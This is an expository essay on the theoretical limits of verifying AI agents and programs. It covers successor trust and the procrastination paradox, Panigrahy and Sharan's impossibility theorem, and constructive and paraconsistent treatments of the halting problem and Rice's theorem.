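A chain of agents can fail badly if each one trusts its successor completely and their theories don't get weaker. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe one such failure, the procrastination paradox, in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). Suppose one of the agents has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. The first agent reasons that its successor will make sure somebody presses it, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

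Fallenstein had proposed a way for all the agents to use one theory safely. The theory contains an unspecified whole number $\kappa$. If the theory proves a statement about $\kappa$, and $\kappa$ is greater than 0, an agent may infer the same statement about $\kappa - 1$. This rule is sound if $\kappa$ is 0, because then it never applies. If it is sound for one value, it is sound for the next, so by induction it is sound for every value.

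An agent using this theory can approve a successor that uses it too, provided that the goal mentions $\kappa$, as in "nothing goes wrong for the next $\kappa$ steps". The agent can infer from the successor's proof only that nothing will go wrong for $\kappa - 1$ steps, but this is enough because building the successor takes one step. The guarantee covers any finite number of steps but not an unlimited future. It therefore also avoids the procrastination paradox, since a deadline of $\kappa$ steps for pressing the button will expire if every agent leaves the task to its successor.

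Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced proof with probability in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds more proofs. They show that it comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable, and to assign a probability near 1 to the statement that its theory yields no contradiction within a given computable number of steps. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because a high probability is not a proof. But these results hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes, so they don't certify any particular successor.

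### Accurate, trusted and as good as people

A person who trusts a theory can reason from the assumption that it is sound, even though that assumption isn't available within the theory itself. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025; published at FORC 2026) uses this difference to prove that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has at least some chance of solving every instance of a task that a person can provably solve.

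In the main proof, the task is to say whether a given program stops on every input. For a system $A$, consider this program, whose inputs are another program $P$ and a text $t$:

```
contrary(P, t):
    if t is a full record of A judging P
       and A's verdict is "P always stops":
        run P on (P, t)
        output something different from P's output
    else:
        stop
```

Suppose $A$ is accurate. Then `contrary` always stops, because it runs $P$ only when $A$ has certified that $P$ always stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ can give this short proof, but $A$ itself can never certify that `contrary` always stops. If it did, there would be a record $t$ of the certification, and running `contrary` on its own text and $t$ would have to produce an output different from itself, which is impossible.

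An accurate $A$ fails to certify `contrary` whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust affects only whether people count as having solved the problem, because their proof assumes that $A$ is accurate. $A$ may be able to prove that `contrary` always stops *if* $A$ is accurate, but it lacks the premise that it is accurate and can't safely adopt it, because it would then certify `contrary` and be wrong.

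For example, suppose $A$ certifies exactly the programs that ZFC proves always stop. People who use only ZFC can't do better than $A$, while those who trust $A$ can, but only because they have added an assumption that ZFC doesn't prove. The theorem therefore compares a weaker set of axioms with a stronger one, and it would apply equally if a second AI system trusted the first. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that the assumption of trust is crucial. Unlike the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem, they do not claim that human minds surpass all machines.

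They also consider extending $A$ to a new system $A'$ that can certify `contrary`. The same construction then gives a new program that $A'$ cannot certify. People can certify this program only if they also trust $A'$, which is a further assumption. People stay ahead by adding an assumption each time, and a machine could do the same.

Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust in a verifier to rest on a proof, on tests or on both. But the basis for that trust affects whether people have really solved the instance. If engineers trust a verifier because it has made no mistakes in a million tests, their belief that `contrary` always stops is no more certain than that evidence. If the verifier is wrong about some program, `contrary` may run for ever, and the engineers' short proof has a false premise.

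Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their examples are worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI system judging them may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. Their theorem extends to harm in place of halting, provided that $A$ always stops and does no harm itself. Another version covers systems that give probabilities, which need only be right to within 0.25. For such a system, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

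Another version concerns a decidable question. For any number $N$, consider a program that runs $A$ to check whether the program itself will stop within $N$ steps, stops if $A$ outputs "no", and otherwise runs for ever. If $A$ is accurate, the program doesn't stop within $N$ steps. But if $A$ output "no" well before step $N$, the program would stop in time and $A$ would be wrong. So $A$ must either take about $N$ steps or output "don't know". Someone who trusts $A$ can show in a few lines that the program doesn't stop within $N$ steps, even if $N$ is $10^{30}$. Someone who doesn't trust $A$ can still find out by running the program for $N$ steps, so trusting $A$ only saves computing time.

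## The limits in constructive logic

The halting theorem, Rice's theorem and the harming theorem are all proved by assuming that a perfect checker exists and deriving a contradiction. Constructive logic accepts this way of proving that something doesn't exist, so the main results hold without the law of excluded middle. Constructive logic does change what one may claim about a single program, or about two searches of which one must succeed. Whether a theorem is about programs or functions also begins to matter.

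### The halting proof line by line

The halting proof used a program `halts(p, x)` that always returns yes or no, and a program `twist` that calls `halts` to check whether a program stops on its own text and then does the opposite. It has four steps:

1. `halts(twist, twist)` returns yes or it returns no. Running `halts` shows which, because it always answers, so this step is constructively valid.
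2. If the answer is yes, `twist` loops for ever on its own text. This follows from reading the code.
3. If the answer is no, `twist` stops, for the same reason.
4. The answer is wrong in both cases, so `halts` does not decide halting.

The proof never claims that an arbitrary program either stops or runs for ever, which is where excluded middle would come in.

The textbook version of the halting proof ends with a program that halts exactly when it does not. Deriving a contradiction from this doesn't require excluded middle to split the argument into a case where the program halts and a case where it doesn't. Let A be the statement that it halts, and suppose that A holds exactly when not A does. If A held, not A would hold as well, which is absurd, so not A is proved. But not A implies A, so A holds too, which is a contradiction. The argument uses the assumption A twice, which logics without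 contraction don't allow.

`twist` also gives an explicit case in which the candidate fails, and constructive mathematicians value such cases. Adding a comment to the code of `twist` gives a different text, and the candidate is wrong about that program too, so one can write down as many errors as one likes. The earlier argument for infinitely many errors was less direct, because it added a table of right answers that might not be known to anyone.

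### The case split in Rice's theorem

The standard proof of Rice's theorem assumes that `silent`, the program that never outputs anything, lacks the property $P$. If `silent` has $P$, the proof uses the negation of $P$ instead. Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, objects that this step uses excluded middle, because it assumes that `silent` either has $P$ or lacks it. He says the diagonal argument uses it too, because it has to assert that the contrary program either halts or doesn't. He concludes that Turing's argument is not valid in constructive logic.

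The diagonal argument doesn't need that assertion, as the four steps show. The case split on `silent` doesn't need excluded middle either, because the proof has supposed that some program decides $P$. Running that program on `silent` gives a yes or no answer, which is right by assumption, so it settles which case holds.

The case split would be valid even without a decider, because the aim is to derive an absurdity. If A leads to an absurdity, that is a proof of not A. If not A also leads to an absurdity, then we have an absurdity without assuming either one. So a proof of a negative statement can always split on whether A holds, and can do this for any finite number of statements.

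*Parametric Church's Thesis* (Forster, 2021) gives two computer-checked proofs of Rice's theorem that use neither excluded middle nor the axiom of choice. One splits into cases according to whether the program without outputs has the property, and the other splits only on the decider's answer. Forster also cites a fully constructive proof that he and Gert Smolka checked by computer in 2017. Brossard does not mention that proof when discussing earlier work.

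### Two programs for every polynomial

Brossard's own proof avoids the case split with a neat construction. He starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, instead of from halting. Let `good` be a program with $P$ and `bad` a program without it. For each polynomial $D$, write:

```
S1(x):
    try all whole numbers until D = 0
    run good on x and output the result

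S0(x):
    try all whole numbers until D = 0
    run bad on x and output the result
```

We now run the supposed decider on both programs, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and subtract the result for `S0` from the result for `S1`. If $D = 0$ has a solution, `S1` computes the same function as `good` and `S0` the same function as `bad`, so the difference is 1. If there is no solution, neither program ever outputs anything. They then compute the same function, so the decider must give the same answer for both, whether or not `silent` has $P$, and the difference is 0. We could therefore use the difference to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

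For example, let $P$ be the property of stopping on input 0, and let $D$ be $x^2 - y^2 - z^2 - 1$. The search finds the solution $x = 1$, $y = z = 0$, after which `S1` stops and `S0` loops. If $D$ is $x^2 + 1$ instead, both programs search forever. Brossard has also written the search as a C program that takes a polynomial as input and stops only if it finds a solution. Like `HaltHarm`, this is one fixed program, and no algorithm can determine for every input whether it stops, although it is easy to see that it doesn't stop on $x^2 + 1$.

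The construction doesn't depend on polynomials. If the first line of each program were replaced by "run $T$ on $w$", the same subtraction would decide whether the machine $T$ stops on $w$. Using polynomials doesn't avoid the diagonal argument either, because the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem is derived from that of the halting problem. Matiyasevich's theorem implies that one can compute from each program a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops on its own text. A decider for polynomial equations would therefore decide halting, which the diagonal argument rules out.

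Brossard relies on a library of undecidability proofs checked in Rocq, formerly Coq. Forster and Kunze describe the library in *A certifying extraction with time bounds from Coq to call-by-value λ-calculus* (2019). Every proof in it is a chain of reductions starting from the halting problem for Turing machines. Brossard presents the undecidability of halting as a consequence of arithmetic rather than self-reference, but the arithmetic result he starts from depends on self-reference.

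His proof is also less informative than the diagonal proof, because it doesn't produce a program that a given verifier misclassifies. In constructive logic, "no program decides $P$" is equivalent to "every program fails to decide $P$", though he calls the second stronger. A stronger result would give a method for finding, for each candidate program, a case it gets wrong.

### What the formal proof assumes

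Brossard has also formalized his proof in 1,919 lines of Rocq. Rocq lists no axioms for the theorem, but this is because the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem is one of its premises. The theorem states that if no function separates the solvable polynomials from the unsolvable ones, then no function decides $P$.

To obtain the premise, Brossard adds an axiom stating that no function correctly decides, for every list of constraints of the forms $x = 1$, $x + y = z$ and $x \cdot y = z$, whether the list is solvable. He describes the axiom as a pointer to a result that Dominique Larchey-Wendling and Forster had already proved in *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)* (2020). But he also explains that in their library, "undecidable" means that if some function decided the problem, some function would list all the Turing machines that never halt. The axiom instead states that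 no deciding function exists. This is an additional assumption, because Rocq's logic can't prove it without further axioms.

The formal proof also defines a program in an unusual way, as any function that takes an input and a number of steps and returns either an output or nothing. Such a program has no text, so the decider receives the function itself and can in effect only try inputs and numbers of steps. A much simpler argument shows that such a decider fails. Whatever the decider tries on `silent` before answering, some other program returns nothing in all those trials but behaves like `good` or `bad` later.

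Real verifiers can read code. The construction with `S1` and `S0` also covers them, because one can mechanically write the text of both programs for any $D$. However, Brossard's formal proof doesn't include this case.

### Decidability for a single program

In classical logic, it is trivially decidable whether one given program is clean, because either the program that always answers "clean" or the one that always answers "not clean" is right. In constructive logic, one can call the question decidable only if one can supply the right program, which requires knowing the answer. Wiles made this possible for the Fermat program when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody can yet call the question decidable in this sense for a similar program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

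But nobody can assert that it is undecidable either. If neither of the two programs were right, the search program would be both not clean and not not clean, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to any finite collection of programs, so constructive logic doesn't make any single program undecidable. Similarly, without a way to compute the busy beaver number $BB(7910)$, one can't assert constructively that it exists, but one can refute the claim that it doesn't.

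The constructive sense of "decidable" is closer to what someone choosing whether to release a system wants to know, but it doesn't make the answer any easier to find.

### Functions in place of programs

Undecidability proofs on paper rarely specify a Turing machine in full. They describe a procedure and leave the reader to accept that some machine can carry it out. A proof assistant requires every detail, which makes proofs about machines very long. *Synthetic computability* avoids this by using functions instead of machines. In *constructive type theory*, the kind of logic on which Rocq is based, every function definable without extra axioms is computable. One can therefore call a question decidable if some function returns "true" on exactly the inputs whose answer is yes.

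This makes negative results harder to state. The type theory proves that no Turing machine decides halting, but it doesn't prove that no *function* does, because excluded middle and the axiom of choice can be added without contradiction. Excluded middle implies that every machine either halts or doesn't, and choice then provides a function that gives the correct answer for each machine. As *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq, A Constructive Approach to Finite Model Theory* (2020) points out, the theory is consistent with the assumption that every problem is decidable.

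In 2019, Forster, Dominik Kirst and Smolka therefore defined a problem as undecidable if the halting problem for Turing machines reduces to it. Proving a problem undecidable in this sense shows that anyone who could decide it could also decide halting, but does not assert that no function decides halting.

*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* uses this approach for the theorem about finite structures that Gumbau Mezquita applied to AI. It first reduces halting to the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle with a finite set of cards that each have one string on the top half and another on the bottom. The problem is to determine whether some row of cards, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top and the bottom. An algorithm can decide whether some row spells a given pair of strings, one along the top and the other along the bottom, because only finitely many rows have the right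 length. Deciding whether a matching row exists at all is as hard as the halting problem. A second reduction leads from the puzzle to sentences about finite structures.

A conditional theorem of this kind is still good evidence that nobody can write a decider. Forster and Kunze built a tool that translates functions from a fragment of the type theory into programs, each with a proof that the translation is correct. If someone defined a halting decider in that fragment, the tool would turn it into a program that decides halting, and no such program exists.

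### Church's thesis, excluded middle and choice

One can also add the missing premise as an axiom. This axiom, called *Church's thesis*, states that every function from whole numbers to whole numbers has a program that computes it. Unlike the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns the informal idea of an algorithm, it is a precise statement that a theory can include or contradict. It implies that no function decides halting. If one did, some program would compute it, and `twist` would refute that program.

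But excluded middle and choice together give a function that decides halting, so a theory with all three axioms is inconsistent. Forster (2020) shows in *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* that weak forms of excluded middle and choice are enough. We need only assume that every program is either clean or not clean, and that we can collect infinitely many yes-or-no answers into a function when each question has exactly one right answer.

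Any two of the three axioms give a different kind of mathematics:

- **Excluded middle and choice.** This is ordinary mathematics. A function decides halting, but no program computes it.
- **Church's thesis and choice for infinite lists of questions.** The Russian school of constructive mathematics works with these axioms. They refute the claim that every Turing machine either halts or doesn't, since a function could otherwise collect the answers. This doesn't mean that some particular machine does neither, which would be a contradiction.
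- **Church's thesis and excluded middle.** Every machine either halts or doesn't, but no function records which. Forster conjectures that this combination is consistent in Rocq's type theory, where a proof that something exists doesn't in general provide a function that finds it.

Stronger forms of choice can contradict Church's thesis even without excluded middle. Under Church's thesis every function has a program, so one might want a function `code` that chooses a program text for each function. If two functions count as the same whenever they give the same output on every input, `code` must assign them the same text. One could then check whether a function is zero everywhere by comparing its text with the text for the zero function. This would answer every "never" question and therefore decide halting, so Church's thesis rules out `code`.

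Rice's theorem raises a related difficulty. Its proof needs a single function that turns every machine $T$ and input $w$ into the text of the program `N`. Church's thesis guarantees that a text exists for each $T$ and $w$, but doesn't provide a function that finds them all. Choice would provide one, but we would then have to give up excluded middle. Forster's 2021 paper instead adds the assumption that one can fix one of a program's inputs and compute the text of the resulting program, which programmers take for granted. Rice's theorem then follows without choice, and the theory seems to remain compatible with excluded middle.

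Forster's version of the axiom doesn't specify which machines run the programs, so the machines could consult a halting oracle, like the agents in Nayebi's theorem. Ordinary halting would then be decidable, and the theorem would apply instead to harder questions about the oracle machines. The conclusion that ordinary halting is undecidable requires Church's thesis for ordinary programs.

Some constructive mathematicians, including Brouwer's school, reject Church's thesis. Stephen Kleene explained the conflict with an example in a 1953 lecture. His example can be restated in terms of an agent that makes one yes-or-no choice each day. On day $n$, the agent's choice must differ from program $n$'s answer on input $n$, if there is one. To check the first $N$ choices, a monitor runs each of the first $N$ programs for $N$ steps. For every $N$, some list of $N$ choices passes this check.

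But if the agent is a program, it has a number $c$, and its choice on day $c$ breaks the rule. Under Church's thesis, every infinite sequence of choices comes from a program, so every sequence eventually fails. Brouwer's *fan theorem* states that if every sequence eventually fails a check of this kind, then all of them fail within a single fixed number of days. No such number exists here, so Church's thesis and the fan theorem contradict each other. Classical mathematics avoids the contradiction because some infinite sequence obeys the rule, although no program produces it.

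### Two searches and Markov's principle

Post's observation that a question is decidable if both it and its negation are semi-decidable also depends on the logic. Suppose a company has two searches it can run on any agent in a certain class. One runs the agent on every input and stops if the agent outputs the forbidden word. The other looks for a proof that the agent is clean, and somebody has shown that it stops on exactly the clean agents in the class. The company runs both side by side and waits for one to stop.

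The two searches can't both run for ever, because if the first never stops, the agent is clean, and so the second stops. In classical logic, it follows that the company's verifier always answers, but in constructive logic it follows only that the verifier can't run for ever without answering. Proving that it does answer requires *Markov's principle*, which states that a computation that can't run for ever must halt.

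Forster's 2020 survey proves that Post's observation is equivalent to Markov's principle. The example shows how to derive Post's observation from the principle. For the converse, take any computation $C$ that cannot run for ever. Running $C$ semi-decides whether $C$ stops. The claim that $C$ never stops is false, so a procedure that never stops semi-decides that claim. By Post's observation, whether $C$ stops is then decidable, so some function gives the right answer. The answer can't be no, because $C$ cannot run for ever, so it must be yes, and $C$ stops.

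Forster's survey shows that excluded middle for all "eventually" claims is equivalent to Markov's principle plus a weaker form of excluded middle, that every "never" claim is either true or false. For the forbidden word, the weaker form is that every program is either clean or not clean.

Accepting Markov's principle doesn't change what the company's verifier does or how long it takes. A constructive proof that the verifier halts gives a bound on the number of steps it takes, but a proof that uses the principle doesn't. This difference can disappear for a particular computation. Forster reports that Pierre-Marie Pédrot and Nicolas Tabareau proved Markov's principle *admissible* in constructive type theory, which means that if the theory proves, without extra assumptions, that a particular computation cannot run for ever, it can also prove that the computation halts.

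The undecidability results don't need Markov's principle. The earlier proof that no procedure can confirm that a program never stops in exactly the cases where that is true used Post's observation, but there is also a direct proof. Suppose a program `confirm` stops on the text of a program exactly when that program does not stop on its own text. Then `confirm`, run on its own text, stops exactly when it does not stop. This is a contradiction, and deriving it requires neither excluded middle nor Markov's principle.

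Forster's second proof of Rice's theorem shows, in the same way, that a nontrivial semantic property and its negation cannot both be semi-decidable. Without Markov's principle, this is slightly stronger than undecidability, because a property and its negation could both be semi-decidable without the property being provably decidable.

### Machines that run past infinity

Whether halting is decidable can also depend on which machines can produce evidence for a mathematical statement. In a *realizability* model, a statement is true if some machine can produce evidence for it. Evidence for "every Turing machine either halts or runs for ever" would be a machine that takes any Turing machine and outputs which it does. In the model called the *effective topos*, only ordinary Turing machines can produce evidence. None of them can decide halting, so the statement is not true there. Church's thesis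 is true there, because every function in the model comes with a program.

Other kinds of machine give other models. Bauer has studied one based on *infinite-time Turing machines*, which Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis introduced in 2000. *Infinite time Turing machines and an application to the hierarchy* (2011) explains that these machines have the same tape and kind of finite program as ordinary ones, but can continue after infinitely many steps. Step $\omega$ comes after all the finite steps, followed by step $\omega + 1$ and so on. At step $\omega$, the head returns to the start of the tape, and any square that has stopped changing keeps its final symbol.

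An infinite-time machine can decide whether an ordinary Turing machine halts. It reserves one square, writes 0 on it, and simulates the Turing machine, changing the 0 to 1 if the simulation halts. At step $\omega$ it reads the square, and if the symbol is still 0, the simulated machine never halts. The infinite-time machine can also determine whether a program answers every request, by spending infinitely many steps on each request in turn.

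In Bauer's model, therefore, every ordinary Turing machine either halts or runs for ever, and a function decides which. But *Exploring mathematical objects from custom-tailored mathematical universes* (2022) notes that the full law of excluded middle fails there. Infinite-time machines can't decide which infinite-time machines halt, since the `twist` argument applies to them too.

Bauer showed that the model also contains a function that assigns a different whole number to each infinite sequence of whole numbers. To compute this function, a machine can compare a given sequence with the outputs of all programs until it finds a match, then return that program's number. The search may take infinitely many steps. The function is of the same kind as `code`, which Church's thesis ruled out, and it is impossible in ordinary mathematics because there are more sequences than whole numbers.

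Bauer's model does not help an actual verifier. The proof that no ordinary Turing machine decides halting is constructive, so the theorem also holds in the model. The model contains a function that decides halting, but, as in classical mathematics, no ordinary program computes it. To use the function, a company would need a machine that completes infinitely many steps before it answers.

*Exploring mathematical objects from custom-tailored mathematical universes* also describes a variant in which physical machines provide the evidence. A real verifier is a physical machine, so whether it could decide halting depends on physics, not on which logic we adopt.

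## The limits in paraconsistent logic

Constructive logicians still treat a contradiction as proof that an assumption was wrong, but paraconsistent logicians, who reject explosion, do not have to. *Dialetheists* go further and hold that some contradictions are true. If `twist` could both stop and run for ever on its own text, the contradiction in the halting proof would no longer rule out a halting decider. Some paraconsistent logics block the usual proof, but none of them provides a program that decides halting.

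### Sylvan's dialetheic machines

*Computability is Logic-Relative* (2000), by Richard Sylvan and Jack Copeland, argues that what counts as computable depends on the logic one reasons with. The idea comes mainly from Sylvan, a logician who published his earlier work as Richard Routley. He drafted the essay in November 1995, about seven months before his death. Copeland then edited it and tried to sharpen its arguments, even where he disagreed with them.

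Their argument, as Meadows and Weber (2016), in *Computation in Non-Classical Foundations?*, restate it, starts from a list $f_0, f_1, f_2, \ldots$ of all the computable functions that take one number. Let $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$. One can compute $g$ by finding the $n$th function, applying it to $n$ and adding one. So $g$ is on the list, say as $f_k$, and

$$f_k(k) = g(k) = f_k(k) + 1.$$

The same construction gave the function $D$, which showed that a language whose programs all stop must leave out some computable function. Sylvan and Copeland instead keep the complete list of computable functions and accept the contradiction that follows. They conclude that "there are more algorithmic functions than all algorithmic functions", and that some number may equal itself plus one.

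The orthodox reply is that computing $g$ requires a program that produces the list. If the list contains only total functions, no program can produce it, so $g$ is not computable. If the list also contains partial functions, a program can produce it, but the program for $g$ calls itself when run on $k$ and never stops. Neither side of the equation then has a value, so there is no contradiction. To get a contradiction, Sylvan and Copeland need an algorithm that tells which programs always stop. Meadows and Weber ask whether someone who believes in such an algorithm is still working with anything like the classical computable functions.

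The essay also sketches *dialetheic machines*, which follow a dialetheic logic when a contradiction (a statement and its negation) appears among their inputs or in their output. Agudelo and Carnielli (2008), in *Paraconsistent Machines and their Relation to Quantum Computing*, object that the essay doesn't explain how a negation could "appear" or how the machine would then proceed. They also find obscure its argument that such machines could compute more than Turing machines. On a simple reading, the machines have no extra power. For example, a database could contain both "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" and draw only the conclusions that a paraconsistent logic allows, but it would run on an ordinary computer, and a Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

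In *Paraconsistent computation and dialetheic machines*, Weber (2016) defends the bolder view that some effective procedures can be recognised only in a paraconsistent logic, and relates such machines to the halting problem. Meadows and Weber give an example of what this might involve. Let $H$ be a machine that halts on the text of a program exactly when that program does not halt on its own text. Run on its own text, $H$ halts exactly when it doesn't, so classically no such machine exists. But someone who holds that every algorithmic process one can apparently describe is a computation might accept that $H$ exists and both halts and doesn't halt. A halting decider would then be right to answer both yes and no when asked whether $H$ halts on its own text. In his earliest paper on the topic, Hehner concluded instead from a similar contradiction that nobody had specified a halting function.

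The description of $H$ states what the machine should do but not how. A Turing machine is a finite table of instructions, and nobody has written one for $H$. The description alone is therefore no reason to believe that $H$ exists.

In *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, Copeland and Sylvan defend the separate claim that computability depends on a machine's resources. For example, a machine with a black box that solves the halting problem could decide questions that no Turing machine can. The claim is about which machines are possible, and one can accept it without giving up classical logic.

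### A paradox like the Liar

In *A note on the logic of Turing's halting paradox* (2025), Weber and Cano-Jorge argue that the halting problem is a paradox of the same type as Curry's and the Liar, "This sentence is not true". They show that it fits a recipe for paradoxes that the logician Rashed Ahmad published in 2022. The recipe requires:

- a predicate that behaves like "is true", so that one may pass from a proof of "snow is white" to "'Snow is white' is true", and may infer "snow is white" from the latter;
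- an operator that behaves like "not", so that one may put it in front of any statement that leads to absurdity;
- a sentence that contains the predicate and is equivalent to the result of putting the operator in front of it.

The Liar uses the predicate "is true" and the operator "not". In Curry's paradox, the operator is "if this holds, then everything is true". In the halting case, the predicate is "halts", and the supposed decider answers yes exactly when a program halts. Weber and Cano-Jorge then build a program that behaves like `twist`. Because the decider is always right and the program does the opposite of what the decider predicts, "this program halts on its own text" is equivalent to its own negation.

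Two arguments can share a form and still call for different responses. In the barber paradox, a barber shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves. If he lives in the village, he shaves himself if and only if he doesn't. Nobody gives up a law of logic because of this, since we can easily conclude that no such barber exists. Weber and Cano-Jorge acknowledge in a footnote that the Liar and the barber are in a sense the same, although only the Liar is a problem.

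The halting problem seems closer to the barber paradox than to the Liar. The Liar depends on rules for the word "true" that most people find hard to give up, whereas the halting argument assumes that some program decides halting, and there was never much reason to believe this beyond Hilbert's hope for a general decision procedure.

### Where the derivation can stop

Weber and Cano-Jorge write the argument in a *sequent calculus*, a notation that shows each rule a proof uses. The sequent $A, B \vdash C$ means that $C$ follows from $A$ and $B$. If the right side is empty, the assumptions on the left are absurd. If both sides are empty, absurdity follows from no assumptions, and the theory proves everything.

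This is a shortened version of their derivation. Let $H$ now stand for "`twist` halts on its own text". If the decider is correct, the code of `twist` gives both $H \vdash \neg H$ and $\neg H \vdash H$, where $\neg$ means "not".

| Step | Sequent | Reason | Who can reject the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $H \vdash \neg H$ | the code of `twist` and a correct decider | anyone who denies that the decider exists |
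| 2 | $H, H \vdash$ | $H$ and $\neg H$ together are absurd | logicians who reject explosion, such as Priest |
| 3 | $H \vdash$ | contraction | logicians who drop contraction, such as Weber |
| 4 | $\vdash \neg H$ | reductio: $H$ is absurd, so not $H$ | Ross Brady |
| 5 | $\vdash H$ | step 4 and $\neg H \vdash H$, by cut | logicians who restrict cut |
| 6 | $\vdash$ | steps 3 and 5, by cut | logicians who restrict cut |

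The *cut* rule lets a proof use an earlier result as a premise. Without it, one can keep all the classical rules for "not", "and" and "or", but can't always combine two results into a third. Constructive logicians accept every rule in the table, so, like classical logicians, they reject the assumption behind step 1.

The table doesn't mention excluded middle, which logicians can use to argue by cases from "$H$ exactly when not $H$" to the contradiction "$H$ and not $H$" without steps 2 to 4. Either $H$ or not $H$ holds, and each implies the other, so both hold. This argument is valid in Priest's LP, so the contradiction follows there too, but LP lacks explosion, so the contradiction need not imply every other statement.

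Weber and Cano-Jorge also present a derivation that they describe as having no contraction at any step. But it uses one proof twice, and that proof ends with a contraction, so logicians who reject contraction can reject this derivation too. In the classical version of the calculus, contraction also helps prove excluded middle. The other rules give "$A$ or not $A$, or else $A$ or not $A$", and contraction removes the repetition.

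Rejecting explosion doesn't block a version of the proof that replaces "not" with "implies that $0 = 1$", as in Curry's paradox. Weber and Cano-Jorge derive $0 = 1$ from the supposed decider using only contraction, cut and the rules for "if". Brady can block this derivation by restricting the rule for asserting "if A, then B" after deriving B from A. In LP, the derivation fails because B doesn't follow from A and "if A, then B".

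Either restriction makes a safety case harder to write. Suppose an engineer has established that if all email passes through the monitor, no records leak, and that all email does pass through it. If the first statement uses LP's conditional, the two statements do not by themselves imply that no records leak. The engineer must also assume that the statements involved are free of contradiction.

### Brady and excluded middle

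The Australian logician Brady wants to rebuild mathematics on a logic called MC, for "meaning containment". In it, "A implies B" means roughly that the content of B is part of the content of A. In *Starting the Dismantling of Classical Mathematics* (2018), Brady argues that several diagonal arguments, including the halting argument, produce no paradox without excluded middle. He accepts statements that are equivalent to their own negations, but not contradictions.

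Brady's view seems to conflict with the constructive proof, which doesn't use excluded middle either. But constructive logic allows the step from "A implies not A" to "not A", and Weber and Cano-Jorge point out that Brady's logic lacks this form of reductio. His view is therefore right about his own logic, but only because that logic lacks this step as well as excluded middle.

Brady accepts excluded middle for many statements, which he calls classical, so he also has to explain why it fails for the diagonal program. He says that excluded middle needs support from one of its two sides, which here are that the program halts and that it keeps moving its cursor to the right for ever. He finds no support for either, "especially in light of the classical undecidability results". Weber and Cano-Jorge ask whether this relies on the classical argument. It does seem circular to use the undecidability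 of halting to reject a step in its proof.

A more serious difficulty is that a halting decider would provide the missing support. It always answers, so running it on `twist` settles whether `twist` halts. Either answer then contradicts the code of `twist`, as in the constructive proof. The argument assumes nothing about halting in general.

Brady could still decline to infer that there is no decider, because that inference is another form of reductio. But his systems are supposed to be free of contradictions, so he can't accept that there is a decider either. Weber and Cano-Jorge worry that a statement looping forever between itself and its negation may not be a significant change from the classical situation.

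### Using the same input twice

William Lawvere published a theorem in 1969 that covers many diagonal arguments. To apply it to computable functions, let $\varphi(a, b)$ be a computable function that takes two texts and returns a value in a set $Y$. Suppose that for every computable function $g$ from texts to $Y$, there is a text $p$ such that $g(b) = \varphi(p, b)$ for all $b$. Then every computable function $f$ from $Y$ to $Y$ has a *fixed point*, a value $y$ with $f(y) = y$.

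To find the fixed point, let $g(a) = f(\varphi(a, a))$. This function is computable, so some text $p$ represents it, and

$$\varphi(p, p) = g(p) = f(\varphi(p, p)).$$

A halting decider would provide such a function, with yes and no as the values. Let $\varphi(a, b)$ be its answer to whether program $a$ halts on $b$. For any computable yes-or-no function $g$, there is a program that computes $g(b)$, halts if the result is yes, and loops if it is no. The text of this program represents $g$. By the theorem, the function that swaps yes and no would then have a fixed point, but it has none, so there is no halting decider.

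The proof depends on $\varphi(a, a)$, which uses the input $a$ twice, just as `twist` passes the same text to `halts` both as a program and as its input. Lawvere's general theorem therefore applies to settings that allow copying an input. In some programming languages, a program can use each piece of data at most once. In the simplest of these, the affine lambda calculus, every program stops because each step makes the program smaller. Halting is therefore trivially decidable, but the language is far too weak to express every algorithm.

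Contraction similarly lets a proof use an assumption more than once. Giving it up does not change what programs can do. Ordinary computers still copy texts, and `twist` still runs. Weber and Cano-Jorge also note that it is harder to explain why contraction should fail than why excluded middle should. Explaining why contraction should fail is particularly hard for halting, because the evidence that a program halts is a finite record of its run, which anyone can copy and consult as often as they like.

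### Machines that do two things at once

Agudelo and Carnielli define a *paraconsistent Turing machine* precisely, though it is not the kind Sylvan had in mind. They begin with a Turing machine whose table may contain conflicting instructions for the same state and symbol. They describe its run in logical formulas, including a requirement that each square hold only one symbol at a time. If one instruction is to write 0 and another is to write 1, the formulas imply that the square both contains 1 and does not contain 1.

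In classical logic, every statement would follow from the contradiction. Agudelo and Carnielli instead use a paraconsistent logic and interpret the contradiction as meaning that the machine carries out both instructions, so the square holds both symbols. An instruction can also be restricted to cases where there are several symbols or states.

This resembles *superposition* in quantum computing, where a system can be in a combination of several states. For example, suppose a function $f$ takes 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1, and we want to know whether $f(0) = f(1)$. The machine can put both 0 and 1 on a square, run a suitable program for $f$ once, and check whether the result contains one symbol or two. A quantum computer can also do this with a single use of $f$.

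These machines can't decide any problem that an ordinary Turing machine can't, because an ordinary machine can simulate one by recording which symbols and states are present at each square. Simulating $n$ steps takes $O(n^2)$ steps. The simulation therefore rules out Agudelo and Carnielli's earlier claim, in *Quantum Computation via Paraconsistent Computation*, that their machines solve some problems exponentially faster than any ordinary deterministic machine.

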